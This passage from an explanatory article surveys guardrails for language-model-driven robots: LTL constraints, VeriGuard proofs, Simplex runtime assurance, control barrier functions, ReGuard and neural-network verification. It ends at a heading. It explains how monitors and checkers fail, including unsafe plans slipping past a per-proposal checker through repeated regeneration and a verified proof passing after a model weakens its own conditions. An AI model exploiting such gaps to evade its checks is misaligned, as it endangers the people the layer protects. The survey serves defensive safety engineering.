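A warehouse rule would usually be much simpler than these formulas, some of which had 80 parts. Some of the English paraphrases were also faulty. Bayat and colleagues reviewed the sentences that every model had got wrong and rewrote 29.3% of the paraphrases, after which average scores rose by about ten percentage points. On an older, simpler set of distinct patterns from the VLTL benchmark, the best score was 76% (32 of 42). Earlier tests on VLTL had reported 95% to 100%, so measured accuracy evidently depends a lot on how researchers set up the test.

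All these scores are for sentences with placeholders for objects. A robot's constraints have to refer to a particular door or person, and *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025), which introduced VLTL, found that accuracy dropped severely when models had to link sentences to particular objects. RoboGuard's model has to do this every time it writes a constraint.

The kinds of error matter as much as their number. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), models translated most requirements perfectly or nearly so, but kept failing on two. One of them contained an if-then statement, which the models often wrote in the wrong direction. Consider what this would do to the warehouse rule "if the gate is open, the robot stands still":

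- Correct: □(open → still).
- Reversed: □(still → open).

The reversed rule lets the robot drive while the gate is open, and forbids it to stand still while the gate is closed.

The other requirement was that only the person who started a call may talk, while everyone else may only listen. The models often wrote down only half of this. Reviewers can easily miss such an error because everything that is in the formula is correct. How hard a requirement looked was also a poor predictor of errors. People had rated one requirement as hard, but the models got perfect scores on it, apparently because its structure was regular.

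Software can easily check that a formula is well formed, but a well-formed formula can still have the wrong meaning. *LTLGuard* (2026) used grammar checks and relevant examples to help small models write LTL. With this help, the share of well-formed formulas from Mistral-7B rose from 10.0% to 92.8%, yet only 38.5% had the right meaning. The larger Qwen2.5-14B reached 78.6% in its best configuration. Owners who want to run the constraint-writing model on the robot itself may be limited to models of about this size.

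Researchers can calculate these percentages because they already have the correct formulas, which a new warehouse lacks. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) points out that in a new domain, the only formal statement of what a rule means may be the specification that someone is trying to check. Somebody who knows what the rule was for then has to check the formula by reading it.

### Having people check the translation

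In *Plug in the Safety Chip*, Yang, Raman and colleagues (2024) had experts write constraints in English, used GPT-4 to translate them into linear temporal logic (LTL), and required the experts to verify the formulas. An automaton then tracked the planner's actions one at a time. If the next action would break a constraint, the system blocked it, explained the violation to the planner and asked for a different action.

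Yang and colleagues tested this on 20 tasks in simulated homes, with up to five constraints per task. One set of constraints concerned only the order in which the robot entered rooms, such as "Don't go to kitchen before bathroom". The other covered how the robot handled household objects, such as closing the fridge after opening it. The table shows the results in per cent. A run counts as safe if the robot never broke a constraint, and as successful if it completed the task.

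| Method | Rooms: safe | Rooms: successful | Objects: safe | Objects: successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner without the constraints | 38 | 90 | 30 | 94 |
| Constraints in the prompt | 56 | 100 | 56 | 100 |
| Constraints in the prompt, reworded by experts | 54 | 100 | 62 | 96 |
| Safety Chip, unchecked translation | 84 | 76 | 94 | 88 |
| Safety Chip, checked translation | 100 | 98 | 100 | 98 |

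Even unchecked formulas worked better than putting the rules in the prompt. But a mistranslated rule can forbid harmless actions as well as allow harmful ones, and only 76% of the room tasks succeeded with unchecked formulas, compared with 98% after the experts had checked them.

The 100% safety rates come from an experiment that scored safety with the same kind of automaton that the guardrail uses to block actions, in a simulator that supplied the true position and condition of every object. The rates therefore show that the software enforced the verified rules, but they can't reveal a hazard that the experts forgot to write a rule about.

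Yang and colleagues also tried Safety Chip on a Spot robot in a room with 23 objects and landmarks, using two tasks and up to ten constraints per task. The robot was safe in every run with Safety Chip, compared with 34% of runs when the constraints were only in the prompt. With more than five constraints, the prompt-only planner was never safe. When a task contradicted its constraints, Safety Chip stopped the robot, while the other planners tried to finish the task. Yang and colleagues assumed in these trials that the verified formulas contained no translation errors and that there would be no mechanical failures.

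Experts can review Safety Chip's rules because the rules stay fixed while the robot works. RoboGuard skips that review so that its constraints can change with the robot's surroundings. Fixed rules might well be better for a warehouse with a stable layout, but a robot exploring an unfamiliar building would need somebody to approve new formulas every few minutes if experts had to review its rules.

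The reviewers also have to know LTL. Yang and colleagues rely on earlier research that found verifying a formula easier than writing one, even for experts. Reviewers can still make mistakes, though. In the doorway example, specialists published a formula that is looser than the comment beside it.

Bayat and colleagues suggest a check that people without training in logic could do. Their system translates the formula back into English and asks the user to confirm it before any controller uses it. The system translates with fixed grammar rules rather than a language model, so the English follows the formula closely. For the doorway constraint, the English would be roughly "always, if the robot is at the doorway, then eventually the robot is not at the doorway". A warehouse manager could notice the word "eventually" and object. But a formula with dozens of parts would become a very long sentence,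 and people may approve it without working through it.

### Proving a policy before use

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), which Google researchers developed for software agents, uses a language model to turn rules into code. The model writes a short Python program, called a policy, that decides whether to allow an action, along with conditions that the policy must meet. The system asks the user about ambiguities and runs automatically generated tests. A program called a verifier then tries to prove mathematically that the policy meets its conditions.

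The proof has the form {*C*pre} *policy* {*C*post}. If the statements in *C*pre are true before the policy runs, those in *C*post will be true when it finishes. For the warehouse robot, *C*pre might be that the speed and the clear distance ahead are not negative. *C*post might be that if the answer is "allow", the clear distance is at least the stopping distance. Tests would try some combinations of speed and distance, while a proof covers all of them.

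In VeriGuard, a language model extracts the numbers the policy needs from the agent's data while the agent is running. If the model reads 0.8 metres of clear floor as 3 metres, the policy may let the robot drive too fast to stop in time, and the proof will still be correct. Engineers who adapted the method to a robot could take the distance from a sensor instead, but they would then depend on the sensor.

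The repair process also needs watching, because a proof could succeed only after the model has weakened a condition. When a proof fails, the verifier reports a counterexample, which the model can use to change either the policy or the conditions. If no user is available to settle an ambiguity, the system chooses the most plausible reading itself. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the proof is sound only if the user has manually validated the conditions, so VeriGuard, like Safety Chip, needs a person to judge what the rule was supposed to mean.

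None of the evaluations involved a robot. In a test of access to hospital databases, VeriGuard made no errors. On web tasks that restricted what certain users could do, it caught at least 99% of the forbidden actions, but 5% to 9% of the actions it blocked were permitted by the rules.

VeriGuard stopped every attack, but so did a simpler guardrail that used a language model to judge whether an action broke the policy. VeriGuard interfered less with the agents' work. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4 completed 85% of their tasks with VeriGuard and 68% with the simpler guardrail, while those running on Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 63% and 40%. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time, attacks had apparently stopped succeeding before the proof was added. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the proof made the agents safer, though a proof may matter more for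 rare combinations of inputs that a benchmark doesn't contain.

### Checking events as they happen

An approved plan can still go wrong on the warehouse floor, for example if a wheel slips or somebody walks into the aisle. Runtime verification checks events in a running system against formal rules. A monitor for the doorway rule would track the robot's reported position and move through the same three states as the automaton above.

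The word "eventually" also prevents the monitor from ever reporting that the robot has broken the rule, because however long the robot has stood in the doorway, it might still leave. The monitor can instead enforce "leave within ten seconds", which requires a language that can express time limits, or try to predict whether the robot will leave.

*Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) proposes using language models to help monitors predict violations and to draft the formal rules. In its example, a model trained on driving records infers that a car will probably brake when a pedestrian is near a crossing, and the monitor uses this forecast to estimate the chance of a violation before one happens. The monitors would remain formal, and people or conventional tools would have to validate each rule a model drafts. The monitors would also check the outputs of any language model running the machine.

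Ferrando's proposal includes no experiments, and he notes that language models may be too slow for monitors in cars or medical robots. He suggests using smaller models, or predictions that a model prepares in advance. He also proposes that a monitor should discard unreliable predictions and return to checking only observed events, so that a bad forecast can't undermine correctness. That works if the system can recognise a bad forecast. A confident but wrong prediction that the pedestrian will wait looks much like a correct one until the pedestrian steps off the kerb. Engineers would therefore still have to decide how much a forecast may influence the monitor, including whether it may ever delay a warning.

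## Can an independent safety layer protect people whatever the model proposes?

Engineers can also build a check that doesn't use language. A warehouse robot already measures its speed and the distance to whatever is in front of it, and a short program can use those two numbers to calculate whether the robot can still stop in time. The program needs no information about the instruction, the plan or the model. If it can also override the model, it is a simple form of runtime assurance.

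Runtime assurance can also override a person. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS, a ground collision avoidance system that engineers had added to the jets in 2014, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with this rescue. Auto GCAS compared the path of a pull-up with a map of the terrain and acted when the two were about to meet, so it didn't need to detect that the pilot was unconscious. It could do the same with a language model at the controls.

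### The Simplex architecture

In the standard design, called Simplex, engineers place a monitor between the unverified controller and the motors, along with a verified fallback controller. For the warehouse robot, the fallback could simply brake in a straight line until the robot stands still. Each cycle has four steps:

1. The unverified controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts where the robot would be, and how fast it would be moving, if it carried out the command until the next check.
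3. The monitor works out whether the fallback could still bring the robot to a safe state from there.
4. If so, the command goes through. If not, the fallback takes over.

The monitor has to check whether the machine can still recover, because a machine can be within all its limits and still be certain to break one. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but braking can't prevent a crash. They distinguish the allowed states, in which no limit is broken, from the smaller set of safe states, from which the machine can stay within its limits indefinitely.

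At 1.2 metres per second, the warehouse robot is in a safe state only if the floor ahead is clear for at least its stopping distance of 0.95 metres. If only 0.8 metres are reliably clear, the fallback has to brake at once. The robot will cover 0.30 metres during the delay and 0.45 while braking, and stop about 5 centimetres from the obstruction, with most of its margin gone. A monitor that checks every tenth of a second should have switched to the fallback earlier, at 1.07 metres, because the robot travels 12 centimetres between checks.

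The fallback must also end in a safe state. For a fixed-wing aircraft, which can't stop in the air, that might mean flying in circles over open ground.

Engineers also have to decide when the unverified controller gets control back. Auto GCAS returns control once the aircraft is clear of the terrain. A language model may well repeat the command that caused the override, since its instruction hasn't changed, and the robot could lurch forward and brake repeatedly. Keeping the fallback in control until a person has looked at the problem avoids this, but the robot blocks the aisle in the meantime.

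### Simplex on a real robot

The monitor's prediction is only as accurate as the equations behind it. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested Simplex on a wheeled robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path, as a delivery robot on a pavement might. They reversed the unverified controller's steering to simulate a fault. The fallbacks were simple path-following controllers, and a computer had checked beforehand which positions and headings each could recover from.

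In a simulation that used the same equations as this check, looking one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough, and the robot strayed by at most 0.98 metres in 4,000 runs. The real robot did much worse. The table totals Jäger and colleagues' results on circular tracks across three arrangements of fallbacks and three curvatures.

| How far ahead the monitor looked | Interventions | Times the robot broke the 1-metre limit | Largest deviation |
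|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.50 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and the delay before the motors respond. Jäger and colleagues made up for this by having the monitor look further ahead, so that it switched sooner. They found how far ahead it needed to look by trial and error, so the real robot's safety depends on testing as well as the earlier check.

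They then let a neural network drive the robot along an outdoor route, with the monitor looking 0.6 seconds ahead. Over three runs the robot strayed by at most 0.41 metres, and the fallback took over about once per run, for roughly a second. The monitor took 0.028 milliseconds per decision on average and 4.13 at worst, so unlike language models that take seconds to answer, it can easily keep up with a control loop that runs twenty times a second.

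### Safety filters and control barrier functions

Simplex either passes a command or replaces it completely. A safety filter can make smaller corrections, such as reducing a proposed speed from 1.2 to 0.8 metres per second.

Most such filters start from a function *h* of the machine's state *s*. Engineers choose it so that *h*(*s*) ≥ 0 for every safe state and *h*(*s*) < 0 for every unsafe one. If the robot must stay at least half a metre from people, *h* can be the distance to the nearest person minus 0.5 metres. The filter then allows only commands that satisfy

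d*h*/d*t* + *α*(*h*) ≥ 0.

Here d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which the margin *h* changes, which is negative while the robot approaches someone. The function *α* is zero when *h* is zero and rises with *h*. The robot may therefore use up its margin quickly when the margin is large, only slowly when it is small, and not at all at the edge of the safe set.

In the 1940s, the mathematician Nagumo worked out a condition that applies only at the edge. With that condition alone, the robot could drive at full speed up to the half-metre line, where it would have to stop instantly. The newer condition makes the robot slow down as it approaches the line.

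If the machine always has at least one command that satisfies the condition, *h* is called a control barrier function. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) shows that a machine that starts in the safe set and always obeys the condition never leaves the set, provided the equations are correct and a few technical assumptions hold. In each control cycle, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted command closest to the proposed one.

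Suppose *α*(*h*) is simply *h* per second, and the robot is driving straight towards someone who is standing still. The distance shrinks at the robot's speed *v*, so d*h*/d*t* is −*v*, and the condition becomes

*v* ≤ (distance − 0.5 m) per second.

If the language model keeps proposing 1.2 metres per second, the filter does not change the command until the robot is 1.7 metres away. At 1.3 metres, it cuts the speed to 0.8 metres per second. The last column shows what happens if the sensor overestimates the distance by 0.4 metres.

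| True distance | Speed allowed, correct sensor | Speed allowed, sensor reads 0.4 m long |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 m | 1.2 m/s | 1.2 m/s (limit 1.6) |
| 1.3 m | 0.8 m/s | 1.2 m/s |
| 0.9 m | 0.4 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0.4 m/s |

With the faulty sensor, the robot keeps going until it is 0.1 metres from the person. The reported distance satisfies the inequality throughout, so this would be a silent failure, meaning that the system authorises an unsafe action while every component reports normal operation.

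The filter also must not require more braking than the robot can deliver. With this choice of *α*, it never requires more than 1.2 metres per second squared, and the robot can manage 1.6. If engineers made *α* four times as large to save time, the robot could keep driving at 1.2 metres per second until it was 0.8 metres from the person. Full braking from that speed takes 0.45 metres even without any delay, so the robot would stop 0.35 metres from the person, inside the line.

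If the person in the example also walks towards the robot at 1 metre per second, the margin shrinks at *v* + 1, and at 1.3 metres the condition requires the robot to back away at 0.2 metres per second. This satisfies the formula, but the robot could back into someone standing behind it. With people on both sides, there may be no command that satisfies both conditions, and the robot then needs a separate fallback.

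### Interlocks and shutdown systems

The simplest safety layers of this kind need very little information. The interlock on the warehouse gate needs only a two-position switch and has only one response. A lift's interlocks keep the doors shut while it is moving and prevent it from moving while the doors are open.

An emergency shutdown system does a similar job in a chemical plant. It typically has its own temperature sensor, logic and valve, and it shuts off the feed above a fixed temperature, whatever the main control system commands. The automatic safety functions that stopped the simulated acetone plant played the same role.

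Such devices are relatively easy to verify. A technician can test the gate switch with the gate open and closed and the motors on and off, which covers every combination. The switch doesn't use a map, position estimate or prediction, so errors in these can't affect it. But its only response, cutting the power, still has to be safe. If the robot is holding a pallet in the air, the load may drop unless a brake engages by itself.

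A robot can have all of these protections. A filter might slow it as it nears someone, a Simplex monitor might brake if the filter fails, and a contact switch on the bumper might cut the power if the robot touches anything. If the filter and the monitor both relied on the same laser scanner, they might both fail if it failed, but the bumper switch would still work.

### When the protection is really independent

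Language models change often, sometimes without the customer's involvement. If the safety layer protected people regardless of the model, a warehouse could accept a new model without repeating its safety tests. Hobbs and colleagues call this a major advantage of runtime assurance, because verifying the layer doesn't depend on the main controller's complexity or on later changes to it.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a draft from September 2026, work out when this is true. In their terms, an action is viable if it keeps the machine within its limits and leaves the fallback able to recover. They require the following:

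- Before each decision, the layer computes a set of permitted actions, and the whole set contains no action that isn't viable.
- The model has no other route to the motors. If it proposes anything outside the set, the fallback takes over.
- Engineers have verified that the fallback works wherever the layer may call on it.

The layer may use information from the model only if every action the layer permits is safe whatever the model supplies. For example, it could safely narrow the set of permitted actions to those the model has suggested. A rule that skips the check when the model's reported confidence is high would violate this requirement, because that confidence can be misplaced.

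Under these conditions, Wan and colleagues prove that the probability of breaking a limit during a period of operation is at most

*Γ* + Σ*ε* + *η*.

*Γ* is the chance that the machine's true state is ever outside the range the layer has allowed for. Each *ε* is the chance that the layer miscalculates one permitted set, and Σ adds these up over all decisions. *ε* is zero if fixed, correct software computes the set. *η* covers errors in the fallback and in the engineers' advance analysis. Replacing the model doesn't change the bound, because none of these terms depends on the model.

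A common way of using a checker violates the first requirement. The checker examines each proposal separately, and the model generates another whenever one is rejected. Suppose the checker has a 5% chance of passing an unsafe proposal. If every proposal is unsafe and the checker's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through after *n* attempts is 1 − 0.95*ⁿ*, which is 40% after ten attempts and 92% after fifty. This can happen without any attempt to evade the checker, as long as the model keeps generating different plans.

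The errors may not be independent. If the checker always misjudges the same plans, further attempts may not increase the chance of an error. In the worst case, the chances for each attempt add up, so a limit of three attempts would keep the total at or below 15%. This problem matters most when a second language model, or some other learned component, judges one plan at a time. The speed filter avoids it by computing a range of permitted speeds, which doesn't change even if the model proposes 1.2 metres per second fifty times.

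The choice of model still affects how often people get hurt, because the bound describes the worst possible model. Hobbs and colleagues say that runtime assurance should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it. Suppose the layer works on 98% of demands (occasions when it must act to prevent harm), which is the reliability Hobbs and colleagues give for Auto GCAS. The layer will fail about once in five years if the model causes ten demands a year, and about twenty times a year if it causes a thousand.

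### When the sensors can't tell two situations apart

In a warehouse, *Γ* may be the hardest term to keep small, because the layer may combine many measurements and their errors accumulate. Wan and colleagues point out that if a state estimate has thirteen parts, each independently correct 95% of the time, all thirteen are correct only 51% of the time.

Sometimes the measurements don't contain the answer at all. Suppose a stack of pallets hides part of the aisle. There may be empty floor behind it, or there may be somebody kneeling. Driving past at 1.2 metres per second is safe in the first case but not in the second. Let *p*(miss) be the chance that the layer permits this speed when someone is there, and *p*(refuse) the chance that it refuses when nobody is. Let *δ* measure how well the layer's information separates the two cases, from 0 if it is the same in both to 1 if it always tells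 them apart. Wan and colleagues prove that

*p*(miss) + *p*(refuse) + *δ* ≥ 1.

If the scanner can't detect anything behind the pallets, *δ* is 0. If the warehouse accepts a 1% chance of a miss, the robot must then refuse to drive at that speed at least 99% of the time, even when the aisle is empty. If a mirror or a second camera raised *δ* to 0.6, the robot would still have to refuse at least 39% of the time. No checker, including a language model, can do better with the same information.

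The robot can still work safely if it drives slowly enough to stop within the floor it can see, whether or not someone is behind the pallets. Alternatively, the warehouse can put up a fence so that nobody can be behind them. If neither is possible, the robot has to stop or use some other fallback. These options all take time, money or floor space.

Wan and colleagues report no experiments, and they leave it to others to compute which actions are viable for a particular machine. That computation can be a large part of the work. In Jäger and colleagues' study, checking a single fallback in advance took about 100 minutes on a laptop, even though they described the robot with only two variables.

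### Steering towards recovery

Many machines have no good equations for their surroundings, or receive information about them only as text. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, proceedings of the 2026 IASEAI conference) applies the ideas behind safety filters to such cases. Its guardrail, ReGuard, learns both when to intervene and what to do instead.

The main test used a simulated car that had to steer around obstacles at constant speed. A language model received a description in words, such as the distance and direction of each obstacle, and chose whether to turn left, turn right or go straight. The car could not stop, so refusing to choose would itself have been dangerous.

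ReGuard is a small language model (Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters) that Pandya and colleagues trained by trial and error in the simulator. For each possible action, it estimates how close the car would come to an obstacle or the road edge if it steered as well as possible afterwards. The estimate is positive if the car can still avoid a crash and negative if it can't. This is the earlier distinction between safe and merely allowed states, but ReGuard learns it from simulated crashes instead of calculating it. If the main model proposes an action with a value of zero or below, ReGuard substitutes its own action.

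Pandya and colleagues first let each system steer by itself. The table shows what percentage of drives reached the goal safely and what percentage failed.

| Driver | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reference system with the car's exact position | 85.2 | 13.2 |
| ReGuard | 77.3 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o | 31.7 | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.8 | 76.8 |

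Today's larger models might do better, especially with more time to reason, although a moving car limits that time.

The researchers then had ReGuard supervise three other language models, and compared it with a monitor modelled on Llama Guard, a widely used text guardrail, and retrained to recognise actions that would cause an immediate crash. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models. The monitor had the lowest failure rate because the simulation ended when it raised an alarm, but it didn't help any more drives reach the goal. Adding a separately trained recovery controller to the monitor made little difference, because by the time the next action would cause a crash, it was usually too late to steer away.

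But ReGuard failed in nearly a fifth of drives, so it isn't a verified fallback. It also overestimated its ability to recover, and classified as unsafe only 56% of the actions from which its recovery later failed. It therefore can't provide Simplex's guarantee, and would be better used on top of a verified fallback than in place of one.

In another simulation, ReGuard also advised a driver, played by another language model, on how to steer, and the failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a driver who responded only to urgent-sounding advice, the rate fell less, from 67.8% to 57.1%. Pandya and colleagues gave ReGuard the correct direction in these runs, so it only had to phrase the advice, and they didn't test it on real drivers. In a third setting, ReGuard kept simulated shopping baskets within a budget in seven cases out of eight, as did GPT-4o without special training.

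Training ReGuard requires a simulator that reliably shows which actions end in harm. ReGuard works only for the limits used in training, so a warehouse that changed its rules would have to retrain it.

### What the protection costs

A cautious layer slows the work down. If engineers know that the scanner may overstate distances by 0.4 metres, they can have the filter assume that the person is 0.4 metres closer than measured. The general rule, as Or describes it, is to authorise only actions that meet the limits in every state consistent with the evidence. At a measured 1.3 metres, the robot drives at 0.4 metres per second instead of 0.8, and it stops 0.9 metres from a person even when the scanner is accurate.

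If the filter applied the same limit to objects, the robot could never pick up a pallet. Engineers have to write an exception for the pallet and make sure it doesn't also cover a person standing beside it. Auto GCAS has similar exceptions, since a system that prevents flight near the ground would otherwise prevent landing. It also stays off during aerial refuelling and when a component it depends on has failed.

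Unnecessary interventions can lead people to disable a safety layer. During the development of Auto GCAS, which pulls aircraft up to keep them from hitting the ground, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn it off. Its designers therefore put doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot ahead of preventing collisions. In 1995, they had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. They concluded that a recovery wouldn't count as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. That leaves little room for error, but pilots might have turned off a system that intervened earlier.

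Corrections can be rough, and switching back and forth at the edge of the safe set wears out motors and brakes. Hobbs and colleagues expect filters to avoid this because they adjust commands gradually. Jäger and colleagues list it as a weakness of filters too, because small fluctuations can turn the limits on and off. Noisy sensors may explain why the two papers disagree.

The fallback often takes the most design effort, since it has to be safe from every state in which the layer lets the model operate. Suppose a raised pallet tips over if the robot brakes harder than 1 metre per second squared. Stopping from 1.2 metres per second would then take 1.22 metres instead of 0.95, so the monitor has to detect whether the load is raised. A wet floor or a ramp also changes the distance. If the engineers verified the fallback only with the load lowered on a dry, level floor, the layer should restrict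 the robot to those conditions, even though this rules out some of the work its owner bought it for.

### Hazards without a formula

All of these layers act on quantities that the machine can measure or estimate, such as distance, speed and temperature. A robot parked across a fire exit isn't moving or touching anyone, so it satisfies every limit worked out above. The fallback may even have stopped it there. A distance limit is also the same for a robot arm holding a cup of boiling water as for one holding a cup of cold water. A control barrier function, as Or points out, can't determine whether the site's rules permit an action or whether the state estimate is valid.

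Engineers can make some of these hazards measurable. For example, they can mark the fire exits on the map and forbid the robot to stop there, which works as long as somebody marks every exit and keeps the map up to date. Researchers are also trying to make filters enforce rules that depend on what a scene means. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes earlier work that placed control barrier functions around vision-language-action models, in one case to prevent collisions and in another to enforce such rules.

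*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) gives the filter its rule in plain language. A learned critic estimates from the robot's observations whether the proposed action would break the rule. If so, a second controller, trained to act as safely as possible, takes over. This resembles Simplex, but the monitor and the fallback are both learned, so the filter may misread a rule or an image much as the main model does. A braking monitor can still run underneath the filter and stop the robot before it reaches anyone the scanner detects, but it won't detect the boiling water.

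## What can be proved about a guardrail?

Several of the guardrails described so far come with a proof. RoboGuard's proof assumes that a model has written the right constraints, and the proof behind a control barrier function assumes that the machine's equations are correct. How useful a proof is to somebody working in the aisles depends on what it proves. Engineers might try to prove that the language model never proposes a dangerous movement, that the guardrail never lets one through, or that the robot never hits anyone. A proof about the model has to cover every possible output for every instruction. A guardrail may be only a dozen lines of code, so a proof about it can be short. A proof that the robot never hits anyone also has to account for the brakes, the floor, the scanner and the people.

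### Checking a neural network for every input

Neural-network verification covers every input in a stated range at once, as VeriGuard's proofs do for short programs. Engineers give a verifier the network, the range of inputs and a condition on the outputs. The verifier proves that the condition holds throughout the range, finds an input for which it fails, or stops without an answer.

A very small network shows how this works. It takes the distance *d* to the nearest person, in metres, and outputs a speed *v* in metres per second:

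*v* = max(0, *d* − 0.5) − max(0, *d* − 1.7).

Each "max" is a neuron that outputs zero unless the number inside it is positive. Together, the two neurons reproduce the previous section's speed limit, which rises from zero at half a metre to 1.2 metres per second at 1.7 metres. Suppose engineers want to prove that *v* never exceeds 1.2 when *d* is between 1.5 and 2.5.

The quick method calculates the range of each neuron separately. The left one lies between 1.0 and 2.0 and the right one between 0 and 0.8, so *v* can't exceed 2.0. This bound is too loose to prove the condition, because it combines the left neuron's value at 2.5 metres with the right neuron's value at 1.5 metres. The verifier therefore splits the range of distances at 1.7 metres, where the right neuron switches on. Below 1.7 metres, *v* is *d* − 0.5, which is at most 1.2. Above it, *v* is (*d* − 0.5) − (*d* − 1.7), which is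 always 1.2. Both parts meet the condition, which completes the proof.

Each neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 such neurons could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. Verifiers can avoid checking every case separately because many neurons can't switch within a small range of inputs, and tighter bounds let them rule out whole groups of cases.

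*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest between thirteen verifiers. One of its standard problems uses 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first checked these networks, a proof took from seconds to days, and some attempts never finished. The contest now allows 116 seconds. The table shows the range of networks people entered. A parameter is one of the internal numbers a network learns in training.

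| Task of the network | Parameters | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Steadying a simulated drone | 275 | Does the drone settle from every state in a region? |
| Collision advice for aircraft | 13,000 | Is the advice acceptable for every position and speed in a range? |
| Recognising images with a small transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | Does the label stay correct if each pixel changes by at most 1/255? |
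| Recognising indoor objects from a moving camera | 466,000 to 7.4 million | Does the label stay correct if the camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre? |
| Recognising everyday objects in photographs | 138 million | Does the label stay correct if chosen pixels change slightly? |

Verifiers can run out of time on any of these networks, so we can't assume that anyone can prove something useful about the largest one listed. The claims to be proved also become narrower as the networks grow. For small controllers, the proof is meant to cover every state the machine could be in, but for the indoor camera it covers only a movement smaller than the width of a hair, so the robot needs a new proof after driving another metre.

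A wrong proof could be worse than none, and verifiers can have bugs. The contest therefore gives ten points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Usually nobody knows the right answers beforehand, so one set of problems contains deliberately hidden violations to catch verifiers that claim a proof where none is possible. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, wrote most of the runner-up verifier over two months. This result suggests that such tools are becoming easier to build, although somebody still has to establish that they are correct.

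Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a network very close to a limit may break the condition on one computer and meet it on another.

### Why a language model's full behaviour is out of reach

Language models have billions of parameters, and they are transformers, which are hard to verify. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) explains that the errors in a verifier's bounds accumulate from layer to layer, until the bounds are too loose to prove anything. The designers of the contest's image-recognising transformer cut it down to two or three layers to make it tractable, and it labels only about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

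Even with faster computers, engineers would still have to decide what to prove. With images, they can try to prove something about every picture that differs from a given one by a tiny amount per pixel. Sentences can't be grouped so naturally, because similar wording doesn't guarantee similar meaning. "Drive towards the man" and "Don't drive towards the man" differ by one word, while two instructions with the same meaning may share no words.

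Since a language model picks its words at random, a proof also has to account for every answer it might give. If a model chooses among 100,000 words at each step, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of a hundred words. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) show in *BEAVER* that a verifier can still prove bounds on the probability that a model obeys a rule, one prompt at a time. The verifier treats the possible answers as a tree that branches at every word, always follows the most probable unfinished branch, and checks each finished answer against the rule. Suppose the answers found so far to obey the rule have a total probability of 0.90 and those found to break it 0.04. The remaining 0.06 is undecided, so the model obeys the rule with a probability between 0.90 and 0.96. More computing narrows this range, and the bounds are valid whenever the verifier stops.

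Wadhwa and colleagues did this for models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using rules about private data, insecure code and toxic language. With the same budget, their verifier certified prompts as risky up to 7.6 times as often as a method that draws random answers. For a warehouse robot, though, the prompt usually includes the current map, so nearly every instruction would require a new proof. The method also needs a rule that software can apply to the answer alone, but whether a robot's plan is safe also depends on where people are standing.

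Two 2026 papers indicate how far away a more complete proof is. *Vertex-Softmax* reviews the guarantees available for large language models and finds that they cover software wrapped around the model, samples of prompts, tests or records of actions, but not the network's own worst-case behavior. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* analyzes the network itself, in a model the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. It verifies only how the model closes quotation marks, and only in a specially constructed version that doesn't use the original model's mechanism.

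### Proofs about the guardrail itself

Engineers can realistically prove properties of a guardrail if it is a short program that compares the measured clear distance with the stopping distance. Such proofs used to take specialists a lot of work, but language models can now reduce it. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains why a model's unreliability does little harm here. The model proposes the steps of a proof, and a small program called a proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. So engineers have to trust the checker and the statement they set out to prove, but not the model.

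Many guardrails are themselves neural networks, trained to recognise harmful text. Kezins and colleagues trained three of these to detect toxic language, then tried to prove what they would block. Such a classifier turns a text into a long list of numbers, which its last layer combines into a score. If the score is above a threshold, the classifier blocks the text. Kezins and colleagues ran 10,000 toxic texts through each classifier and drew the tightest box they could around the resulting lists of numbers. They then calculated the lowest score anywhere in the box. They could do this with a formula, because the lowest score is always at a corner. If even this score were above the threshold, the classifier would block every text whose list of numbers fell inside the box.

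All three classifiers failed, even when Kezins and colleagues used several smaller boxes. These failures don't show that any toxic text gets through, because a box contains many points that perhaps no real sentence produces, and a point can't be turned back into a sentence. Even a success would have meant little for the largest classifier, because its single box contained only 23% of the toxic texts that the researchers had set aside for checking. The method also starts from the last layer's input, so it can't detect errors in how earlier layers represent the text.

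### Can a perfect guard exist?

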